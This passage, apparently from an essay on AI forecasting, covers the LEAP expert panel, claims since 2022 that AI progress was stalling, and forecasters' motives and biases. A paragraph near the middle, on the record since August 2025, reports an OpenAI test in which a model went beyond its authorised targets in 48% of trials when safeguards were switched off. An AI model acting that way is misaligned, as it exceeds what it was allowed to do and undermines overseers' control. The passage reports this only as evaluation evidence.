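But forecasters deserve only modest credit for expecting an ordinary economy, since total output and employment seldom change dramatically in 18 months. The LEAP forecasts for 2030 are more interesting. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected the number to fall by more than 4%. These experts expected AI or something else to slow hiring, and whether they were right won't be clear for several years.

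The forecast that looks most like status quo bias is about junior hiring at 15 large technology companies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people with at most a year's experience made up 15% of new hires in both 2019 and 2023, but 7% in 2025. The median expert expected the share to stay close to 7% until 2040, which is surprising because it had just halved in two years. Some panellists thought AI would keep the share low, and others pointed to the economy. A median near today's value can also come from people who expect large changes in opposite directions.

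### The dispute over slow and rapid progress

LEAP panellists read three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. This is the most widely quoted LEAP result, but it turned out to mean something different from what they first wrote.

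But LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from November 2025, argued that nobody can work out a probability from such an answer. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. She would answer 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%) if she gave the average share she should expect, or 10% if she gave the share she thinks most likely, and neither matches the 20% chance she assigns to rapid progress.

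The institute asked the question this way because it can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. It accepted the criticism of the report's wording, and by 2 December had changed it to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Some panellists may have given the probability of that scenario instead, so even the corrected sentence may not describe what they meant.

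The forum post also objected to the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 had to choose this scenario because none fitted their view. The post argued that such an ambitious minimum might pull all the answers towards faster progress. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. People evidently disagreed about what AI could already do in 2025.

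No one has asked the same panellists a differently worded version, so the size of any effect is unknown, but it could be large. The post cites an earlier survey by the institute in which people put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, their median was 1 in 15 million.

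According to the institute's summary of a later LEAP survey, superforecasters expected AI systems to beat their score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028. In a separate complaint, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasts by superforecasters, argues that this summary differs greatly from the full report.

The LEAP question about mathematics was also hard to interpret. Experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes proof is correct, an event they had thought unlikely but far from impossible happened in 2026. Many panellists who gave low numbers cited the Clay Institute's two-year wait, so they were partly forecasting how long mathematicians would take to check a proof. Others doubted that current AI systems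 could produce the new concepts these problems seemed to need, which was a forecast about AI itself.

### How panellists changed their minds

In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP forecasters estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040. They assigned probabilities to levels on a scale of technologies, where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times.

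| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters began below the experts and moved about twice as far, which closed half the gap between them. Their most common choice for the likeliest level rose from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. They may have been catching up with things the experts already knew.

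Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. In the same nine months, AI systems far exceeded the panel's expectations on several benchmarks. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's work suggests that people who want to stay consistent with a published forecast might revise it too little. But the small revisions may also be reasonable, because someone who believes that adoption is the main obstacle learns little about 2040 from a mathematics score in 2026.

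In the 2026 survey, experts also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by then, the experts' date for even odds is roughly 2057. More than a year earlier, AI Impacts' respondents had given 2042 for machines that could do every human task, including physical ones.

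LEAP's experts apparently gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents for an easier target, but the two questions also differ in other ways. LEAP's AGI has to be a commercial product that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and more than half the panel has to agree that it exists. AI Impacts asked only when machines that met its target would be feasible.

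## Claims since 2022 that AI progress is about to stall

The LEAP and AI Digest forecasters gave numbers that anyone can score, but most public argument about the pace of AI is less precise. Commentators write that progress is slowing, that it has hit a wall, or that current systems are about as good as AI will get for a while. Such claims drew wide attention in March 2022, November 2024 and August 2025. AI systems kept improving each time, but the critics were right about some things, including that the source of the improvements had changed.

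### Marcus and the wall of 2022

The first claim came from Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who later called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy". In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus on 10 March 2022, he criticised deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data. He especially doubted that enlarging the networks and their data sets would be enough. The text was more cautious than the title. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and was perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He gave no date and named no score that deep learning would fail to reach.

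Marcus argued that OpenAI's scaling laws described how well a model predicts the next word, which he did not accept as a measure of understanding. He added that the laws were only observations, like Moore's law, and might stop holding. He cited DeepMind's tests of a model larger than GPT-3, in which scaling faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that found bigger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. He proposed combining deep learning with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols, as algebra does. In a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep-learning entries.

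Anyone who checked the DeepMind evidence could have seen that its model, Gopher, gained little from its size in mathematics and logic but had raised the record on MMLU, the exam benchmark in Steinhardt's contest, from 49% to 60%. On 29 March, 19 days after the essay, DeepMind published Chinchilla, which scored 67.5% on MMLU. It was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text with about the same amount of computation. DeepMind had made Gopher too large for the amount of text it was trained on, a fixable mistake that caused part of the weakness Marcus had noticed. Minerva reached 50% on the MATH benchmark three months after Chinchilla, and GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU a year after the essay.

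Marcus had grounds for distrusting enthusiasts, because one of their forecasts of fast progress had failed. He opened with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who told a conference in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning*, he had already suggested that the method might be approaching a wall, and added that he had anticipated this in 2012.

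### Orion and the shortage of text

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the models behind products like ChatGPT seemed to be improving more slowly. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), OpenAI employees who tested the company's next model, code-named Orion, found a smaller improvement over existing models than GPT-4 had brought over GPT-3, and perhaps none in coding. The reason given was a shortage of new training data. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model* cites an estimate that AI companies would use up public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

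One detail sounded worse than it was. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) reports that Orion matched GPT-4 after only 20% of its training, and infers that the other 80% would add little. But diminishing returns were part of the scaling laws from the start. In the version that OpenAI published in 2020, a model's prediction error *L* falls with training computation *C* roughly as

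*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and the next 11% takes another tenfold increase, so companies had to keep multiplying their spending to get steady gains. Going from 20% of a training run to all of it is a fivefold increase, which would cut the error by about 8%. This is a rough estimate, because the law compares finished models, not stages of one run. Still, a modest gain from the last four-fifths of a run doesn't show that the law had broken down.

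The Information's reporters also described a way around the problem. Companies were putting more work into refining models after initial training, and the reporters thought these gains might follow "a different type of scaling law". Initial training, or pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next word of existing text. In reasoning training, the model instead attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, writing out long chains of steps, and the training reinforces the chains that led to correct answers. The model produces much of its own training material this way, so running out of web text matters less. When someone uses the model, it can also use more computation on a question by writing a longer chain.

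OpenAI had released its first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. It reported that the full o1 solved 74% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest, while its ordinary model, GPT-4o, solved 9%. Marketing AI Institute quotes an OpenAI employee who answered the Orion story on 10 November by pointing out that scaling now had two dimensions, training and time of use. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI had published the o1 scores two months earlier.

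Some retellings generalized beyond the evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opens by suggesting that language models had reached a limit. On 26 November, Sparks (2024) concluded in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* that exponential growth in AI might be ending because larger data sets were losing their effect. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI announced o3 and its large gain on FrontierMath.

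The narrower claim has held up well. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and few people considered it a major advance. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its capabilities index, the ECI, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. That gap may exaggerate the limits of pretraining, since companies moved money and staff to reasoning training and presumably neglected pretraining. Reasoning models also start from a pretrained model, so they benefit from any improvement in it.

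### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate. Within hours people were posting its mistakes, such as a mislabelled map of the United States. New Scientist reported signs that progress was slowing. The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) presented GPT-5 as the latest product to suggest that progress on large language models had stalled. Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Is AI hitting a wall?*, gave two reasons for a slowdown: companies had used all the free text on the internet and were running short of computing power.

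The computer scientist Cal Newport made the most careful case, in the New Yorker article *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because of bigger pretraining runs, and that this approach began to falter some time after GPT-4. Companies then turned to post-training, which refines an already pretrained model and includes reasoning training. In his view, this raised scores on particular tests but could not produce more large leaps. He thought AI might stay about as good as it was "for a while".

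Much of the disappointment came from comparing GPT-5 with recent models rather than with GPT-4. Shortly before the launch, Marcus guaranteed in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5* (2025) that GPT-5 would be a lot better than GPT-4. Afterwards, in *GPT-5*, he called the model an incremental advance, barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier. Both statements can be true because, as the blogger Zvi explained in *GPT-5*, the improvement over GPT-4 was large but OpenAI's o1 and o3 had already delivered much of it.

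Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected figures that were publicly available at the time. By METR's estimates, the 50% time horizon was 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5 minutes for GPT-4, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon doubled every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so progress on this measure did not slow. Obsolete saw a possible sign of a relative slowdown because the horizon grew about 33-fold in the first step and about 27-fold in the second, but the first step took 34 months and the second took 29.

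When Obsolete asked New Scientist's reporter for evidence, he pointed to two old benchmarks. One was HumanEval, a coding test on which GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looks smaller only because at most 33 points remained. GPT-5 made a fifth as many errors as GPT-4.

Many users also hadn't tried the best version of GPT-5, which passed each question to a stronger or a weaker model without making this clear. Willison (2025) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick as saying that a user might get one of the best available AI systems or one of the worst, sometimes within a single conversation. On one well-known ranking, GPT-5's strongest setting came first and its weakest fell below GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. This lack of information affected people regardless of what they hoped or feared about AI.

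The reviewers' disappointment did have some basis. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI, against 147 for o3 in April. At 14 points a year, the record should have risen by slightly more than 4 points in that time. The shortfall is too small to mean much because Epoch's 90% interval for o3 alone runs from 145.3 to 148.5. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* sensibly concluded at the time that one modest release does not mean progress has stalled.

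### The record since August 2025

ARC-AGI-2 is a particularly fair test of the August claims because Marcus used it himself. He cited GPT-5's score, which was lower than Grok 4's, as evidence that OpenAI's model was disappointing. The benchmark consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples.

| Date | Highest ECI score | High scores on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
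| Spring 2025 | 147 (o3) | 3% |
| August 2025 | 150 (GPT-5) | 16% (Grok 4), with GPT-5 at 9.9% |
| Late 2025 | 154 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| September 2026 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | above 90% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The August scores on the puzzles come from *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, verified Opus 4.5's score, and OpenAI reported the last score itself in *GPT-6 Astra*. From August 2025 to September 2026 the ECI record rose by 17 points, or about 16 a year, so AI improved slightly faster after the claims of a stall than in the year before them. There is no sign of a halt since then either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) claims further gains in coding, reasoning and vision, and solutions to two problems in black hole physics.

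Newport was therefore right that the method had changed, but he misjudged what it would produce. He had good reason to doubt that the gains from reasoning training would spread, because in 2025 it had helped most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The ARC-AGI-2 scores suggest that the gains did spread, at least to abstract visual puzzles, although companies may have trained their models on similar puzzles.

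Two of the three episodes came after AI progress had already sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the top ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch did this analysis later, so people who wrote about a slowdown in autumn 2024 could not have known about it, but they were describing a period when progress had roughly doubled in speed.

A shortage of data has not stopped progress so far. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, as summarised by Globaia, found no clear bottleneck in data, computing power or algorithms over the next 12 months. METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work and warned that it might have missed some. The estimate that public text would run out between 2026 and 2032 may still be correct, but it is now a weaker guide to when AI will stop improving.

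Complaints about reliability outlasted predictions of a stall. Marcus expected GPT-5 to be reckless, hard to control and prone to stupid errors. A year later, OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised targets when a task was very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model in the GPT-5 series, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the trials, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

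### What Marcus and LeCun say now

Marcus does not accept that he was wrong in 2022. In his reply to the GPT-5 launch, he said that hitting a wall means "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others". He said models still failed in the same ways at chess, reasoning and vision, among other areas. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI.

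That fairly describes much of the essay, which did separate fluency from trustworthiness, but it omits the sentence about limits that deep learning might already be reaching. In *How to Rethink A.I*, published in The New York Times in 2025, Marcus wrote that scaling had "worked for a while" and that luck had started to run out over the last year. If so, scaling kept working for about two more years after he published the essay. He revised the date without counting the earlier one as wrong. He says his most deeply wrong prediction was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

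Marcus's most recent position concerns AGI more than the pace of progress. In his early 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he lists problems he considers unsolved, including invented facts, weak causal reasoning and the lack of a stable model of the world. He quotes his statement from the summer of 2025 that it "beggars belief" to expect solutions to all of them in 24 to 36 months. Critics can check that claim between the summers of 2027 and 2028. He also wrote that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists except in menial work. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 count against that, if they prove correct.

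Some of Marcus's argument may be holding up better than his critics admit. He has long held that AI needs symbols and explicit models of the world. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, on a newer benchmark of unfamiliar games, wrote down the rules of each game in logical form and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them. It scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% on one that let it reuse more of its earlier work. Marcus can say that the system succeeded by manipulating symbols, though his opponents can say that a neural network learned to do this without the separate symbolic machinery he wanted engineers to build. In 2022 he counted DeepMind's Go program as a hybrid because it combined a network with a classical search method. By that standard, almost any successful system might count as a hybrid, which would make his prediction that hybrids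 will win hard to disprove.

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton for work on deep learning, never predicted a general stall. In August 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told Heikkilä and colleagues that "pure" language models trained on text had entered a phase of diminishing returns. He also said that deep learning was definitely not hitting a ceiling if systems learned about the real world from video and other sources. He has since left Meta and started a company to build such systems. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still did not think language models would lead to human-level intelligence. Scores on the ECI and ARC-AGI-2 cannot show whether he is right. The leading models were also no longer pure text models by 2025, so his remark about diminishing returns could be correct but have little bearing on them.

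### Were the critics biased?

In forum debates, people who expect fast progress often argue that predictions of a plateau usually come from wishful thinking and status quo bias rather than a careful look at the evidence. Others have made the same charge to wider audiences. Big Think's *The rise of AI denialism* attributes the belief that AI is stalling to denial, the first stage of grief, over the prospect of machines that surpass us. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, compares people who dismiss AI to those who denied climate change. Mind Matters (2026) objects that the Big Think article names no denialist and treats disagreement as a way of coping.

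The objection is a good one, because "usually" is a claim about frequency, and nobody seems to have collected predictions of a plateau and checked whether the errors leaned toward what the forecasters wanted. Explaining the predictions by grief is even harder to test, because when someone denies being in denial, that seems only to confirm it.

Status quo bias does not explain the best-known critics' forecasts well. By August 2025 AI had been improving fast for years, so anyone who expected this to stop was predicting a change. The bias can explain a forecast of a plateau only if people treat AI's present level, rather than its present rate of improvement, as the status quo. Marcus and LeCun also predicted that something new would have to replace the dominant method, much as chip experts kept predicting the end of optical lithography. Both groups underestimated how far engineers could modify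 the existing approach.

Marcus and LeCun have no simple interest in predicting slow progress. Marcus founded a machine-learning company, which he sold to Uber, and was the executive chairman of a robotics firm when he wrote the 2022 essay. He says he loves AI, or at least what it could be. He stands to gain vindication for the approach he has lobbied for throughout his career, and in *OpenAI's Waterloo?* he describes his "immense satisfaction" that the New Yorker had taken his side. LeCun also has a rival method to promote. If either man is biased, it is probably towards seeing a competitor's faults. That bias would produce pessimistic forecasts about language models and optimistic ones about AI in general, which is the pattern in LeCun's remarks.

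Kunda's account of motivated reasoning suggests looking for one-sided reading, and there is some evidence of it. Marcus welcomed a study from Arizona State University as full vindication, and wrote that it had found his old objection to be true of "the latest, greatest models". The researchers had trained small models from scratch, which is a good way to isolate a cause but does not test the latest systems. Obsolete reports that the Financial Times at first left out part of a comment by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, in which he warned that AI was "still proceeding very rapidly", and added it after he complained. Newspapers shorten quotations for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of motive, but in both cases the slip favoured the writer's argument.

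The forum charge is more plausible for people who announce a wall after every weak product launch and give no reason that could be proved wrong. Few prominent claims are that empty, but some offer little more than a date. *Is AI Winter Upon Us?* (Advisor Perspectives, August 2025) raised the question again after the cool reception of GPT-5. Its columnist had told investors at the start of the year to expect an "AI winter" in tangible progress during 2025. The deadline made that forecast testable, and it failed. The ECI record rose by 11 points between December 2024 and November 2025, and the leading companies' revenue grew almost fivefold over the year. Newport gave no firm date but did name a mechanism, so his mistake can be identified as expecting the gains from post-training to stay narrow. A person can make that mistake while wanting AI to succeed, and Todd, who expected fast progress,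 made a similar one about mathematics.

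## Forecasters with a stake in the answer

Marcus and LeCun both had rival methods to promote, but outsiders can only guess how much this influenced their forecasts. Some other researchers have described their own motives. The stake is obvious for groups such as workers predicting the future of their own jobs and company leaders predicting what their products will do.

### Two researchers who changed their minds

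Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that he had long thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When he wrote the essay, he was 90% confident that it would take 5 to 20 years.

Bengio read a draft of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of AI. He followed the argument but kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He writes that researchers want to see themselves as doing good, so they tend to find "comfort in reassuring arguments", such as the claim that human-level AI was too far off to worry about. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, and the ones he found suggested to him that it was still far from deliberate reasoning.

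This resembles motivated reasoning as Kunda described it, but Bengio admits only to neglecting the risks, not to choosing a late date because he wanted one. The late date would have made the risks easy to ignore however he had arrived at it. His wishes about timing also conflicted, because as a scientist he had reason to welcome an early date. He had spent more than two years on a method that he hoped would help neural networks reason.

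Bengio changed his mind because of new evidence. Within a month or two of ChatGPT's release, its command of language impressed him more than he had expected. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, although he thought its basic design had probably not changed. But he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry", and TIME reports that he needed all winter and much of spring to adjust. If his wishes delayed his change of mind by only a few months, they explain little of an estimate measured in decades. They could have had more influence earlier, when less evidence contradicted them.

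Hinton changed his estimate at about the same time. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him as saying he had thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so. According to Fortune (2023), he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. That excuse is about responsibility and applies equally well whether AI comes soon or late. His old estimate was also close to what AI researchers gave in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it can be explained without a private motive.

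Hinton has not always expected slow progress either, as his forecast about radiologists shows. Fortune (2026) reports that he more recently predicted AI will outdo the world's best mathematicians within a decade, which allows for it to happen much sooner. In late November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium Prize problems.

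People can't reliably report their own motives. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as the reason. Someone who has changed his mind may also remember his old view as more self-deceiving than it was, and researchers who never changed their minds rarely write about the experience. Bengio's account is good evidence that a leading researcher felt drawn to a comforting belief, but not of how much this changed his forecast date or how many of his colleagues felt the same way.

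### Predicting the end of one's own job

In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do several jobs, including their own. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the median number of years they expected, grouped by where they took their first degree.

| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
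| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All occupations | 131 | 169 | 104 |

In every region, researchers expected their own job to last far longer than a surgeon's, about three times as long in North America. Researchers from Asia put the date for their own job slightly after the date for all occupations. That is impossible because AI research is an occupation, though a difference this small may be due to chance. In the same survey, researchers expected AI to be able to routinely find and prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in about 43 years. Part of the gap between that date and the one for their own job probably comes from wording, since respondents to these surveys give much earlier dates for tasks than for occupations.

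People know the hard parts of their own work best, so this need not be vanity. An AI researcher knows how much of her week she spends choosing a question and working out why an experiment failed, but she may think of surgery mainly as cutting and stitching. Hinton seems to have made this mistake with radiologists, who do much more than read scans. If this explanation is right, researchers were more accurate about their own job than about other people's, and their forecasts for surgeons were too early.

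Machines able to do AI research could presumably help automate whatever work remained, which is another reason to put AI research near the end. Few respondents from Europe and North America can have had this in mind, because they left about 50 and 45 years, respectively, between AI research and full automation, when the remaining jobs should follow quickly.

Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence. If researchers had given late dates to protect their standing, those with the most standing should have given the latest ones. This test is indirect, because it uses dates for machine intelligence in general and not for the researchers' own job. Where respondents had studied mattered far more. Those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected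 it in 74.

Nobody can score the forecast for AI research yet, but 80 years or more now looks long. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge. But coding gives fast feedback and clear right and wrong answers, and a researcher who thinks her job is safe would say the rest of her work does not.

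The American public answers in much the same way. In a survey the Pew Research Center published in 2016, 65% expected robots and computers to do much of the work people do now within 50 years, but 80% of workers expected their own job to exist in its current form. The two answers don't quite contradict each other, because "much of the work" could mean a fifth of it. In 2023 Pew reported that 62% expected AI to have a major effect on workers in general over the next 20 years, while 28% expected a major effect on themselves.

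These polls can't show whether workers' forecasts reflect a wish to keep their jobs or knowledge of how hard the work is, because workers have both. Recently retired surgeons would make a good comparison group, since they know the work as well as practising surgeons do but no longer depend on it. If the retired surgeons gave earlier dates, the wish to keep a job would be the better explanation, whereas matching dates would favour knowledge.

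### Living to see it

Some people hope human-level AI will arrive while they are alive, perhaps because they think it could cure ageing. The supposed tendency to predict that a technology will arrive shortly before one's own death is called the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It is an unusually precise claim about wishful thinking because it implies that older forecasters will expect a shorter wait.

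In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive shortly before their own deaths. They compared the dates in a database of 95 predictions with the forecasters' life expectancy. If the pattern held, a woman who was 50 in 1980 and could expect to live to 80 would have named a year shortly before 2010. Armstrong and Sotala found that the predicted dates did not cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths. The most common prediction was roughly 20 years ahead, whatever the forecaster's age.

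They also concluded that experts' predictions looked much like other people's, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) warns that mistakes in their analysis put this finding in doubt. AI Impacts still judged that the Maes–Garreau law probably has no substantial effect on predictions of human-level AI. It found weak evidence that people favour dates about 20 years away, but little evidence that bias is the cause.

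The 2016 survey supports this conclusion with a larger sample. Researchers with longer careers did not expect high-level machine intelligence sooner than those with shorter careers. But career length is a rough guide to age, and half the respondents had worked in the field for six years or less, so the survey could have missed a small effect.

### Promises from company leaders

Company leaders have the clearest reason to predict fast progress, because such predictions attract investors and customers. Lists of failed AI predictions include many forecasts by company leaders and some by the founders of the field.

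| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Not achieved by 1985 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI largely solved within a generation | Not achieved by the 1990s |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | Not achieved by 2021 |
| Elon Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself across America by the end of 2017 | Not achieved by then |
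| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Not achieved by then |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | Disputed |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Not achieved by then |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |

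The self-driving forecasts missed by a wide margin, since driverless cars still provided very few American ride-hailing trips in late 2024.

Nobody can calculate the leaders' success rate from such lists. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* contains 44 statements, six of them by Musk, but it includes only misses. It also isn't confined to people with something to sell, since three of the statements are by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also includes successes. By September 2026 this small site had settled five forecasts and counted four as misses, those by Musk, Altman and Amodei and Hinton's forecast about radiologists. But it covers the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

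Wording affects the verdicts too. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce", and a forecast that something "may" happen is hard to prove wrong. The site gave him partial credit, while the Ledger recorded a miss. Amodei's forecast about code is easier to judge. By October 2026, a year after his deadline, Anthropic was claiming a figure of more than 80% for its own engineers, who presumably use Claude more than most programmers do.

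Anthropic's larger forecast is still unresolved. Redwood Research notes that, as far as its writer knew, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official date for this kind of AI. At Davos in 2025, Amodei allowed slightly more time, expecting systems "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

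Anthropic's employees also have a stake in the company's success, but they don't all expect it to come quickly. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191* that 58% of them expected Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. Mowshowitz, who worries about fast progress and doesn't work there, thought the figure should have been over 95%. If wishful thinking explained these forecasts, the employees should have been more confident than he was.

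Todd thought company leaders were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they expect in six months will take six to 18, which means multiplying their timelines by one to three. Amodei's forecast about code roughly fits this rule, at least at his own company. Zimmer's five-year forecast for self-driving cars would stretch to as many as 15 years, or until 2031. Simon's 20-year forecast would stretch to at most 60 years, but when that period ended in 2025, machines still couldn't do every kind of human work. Naam, whose figures come from real work, would probably judge the leaders more harshly.

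The size of a forecaster's stake doesn't predict the size of the error very well. Simon was a professor with no AI company to promote, yet his forecast was much further off than those of executives with large financial stakes in AI. The executives had better evidence. In 1965 nobody had a measured trend in AI performance to extend, but by 2025 company leaders could see years of benchmark scores and their own unreleased systems.

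Another, more ordinary reason for the leaders' forecasts to run early is that people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, because they imagine the steps going to plan. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported that students had expected to finish their theses in about 34 days but took about 55, which is 1.6 times as long and within Todd's range. Wanting to finish may have contributed to the error, but people also leave out delays that nobody can list in advance.

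### Does money favour short timelines?

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked in AI safety research, argued that money and attention distort the debate about when AGI will arrive. A company that promises to transform the world in five years can raise more money than one that promises it in 50. A group that warns of a danger can ask for money more urgently if the danger is close. People who expect AGI soon sometimes keep their reasons private because they think the details would help others build it, so outsiders can't check those reasons.

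Critics replied that many of the people who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits rather than AI companies. They also described an opposing pressure to say that AGI was far off, which made a researcher sound serious. AI research had twice lost much of its funding after inflated promises, in periods known as AI winters, and many professors feared that more hype would lead to another. Both pressures are plausible, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

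In 2023 Taylor guessed that in 2025 language models would still fail at a word puzzle that asks for exactly 20 words with certain repetitions, or at something similar that people find easy. She later marked this forecast as false in *2025 in AI predictions* and wrote, "I underestimated LLM progress". Her miss suggests that she had given incentives too much weight as a reason to doubt fast progress. It does not refute her argument about them, since people can be paid to say something that turns out to be true.

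Her argument is also about what people say in public, which may differ from what they believe. Simmons and Massey could use cash prizes to test whether football fans believed their predictions, but nobody has a comparable way to test whether an executive believes his forecast or is making a sales pitch, which would not be wishful thinking. Incentives for short timelines also can't explain why so many forecasts predicted slower progress than actually occurred. If money did push those forecasts towards early dates, a stronger influence must have pushed them later.

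### AI models as forecasters

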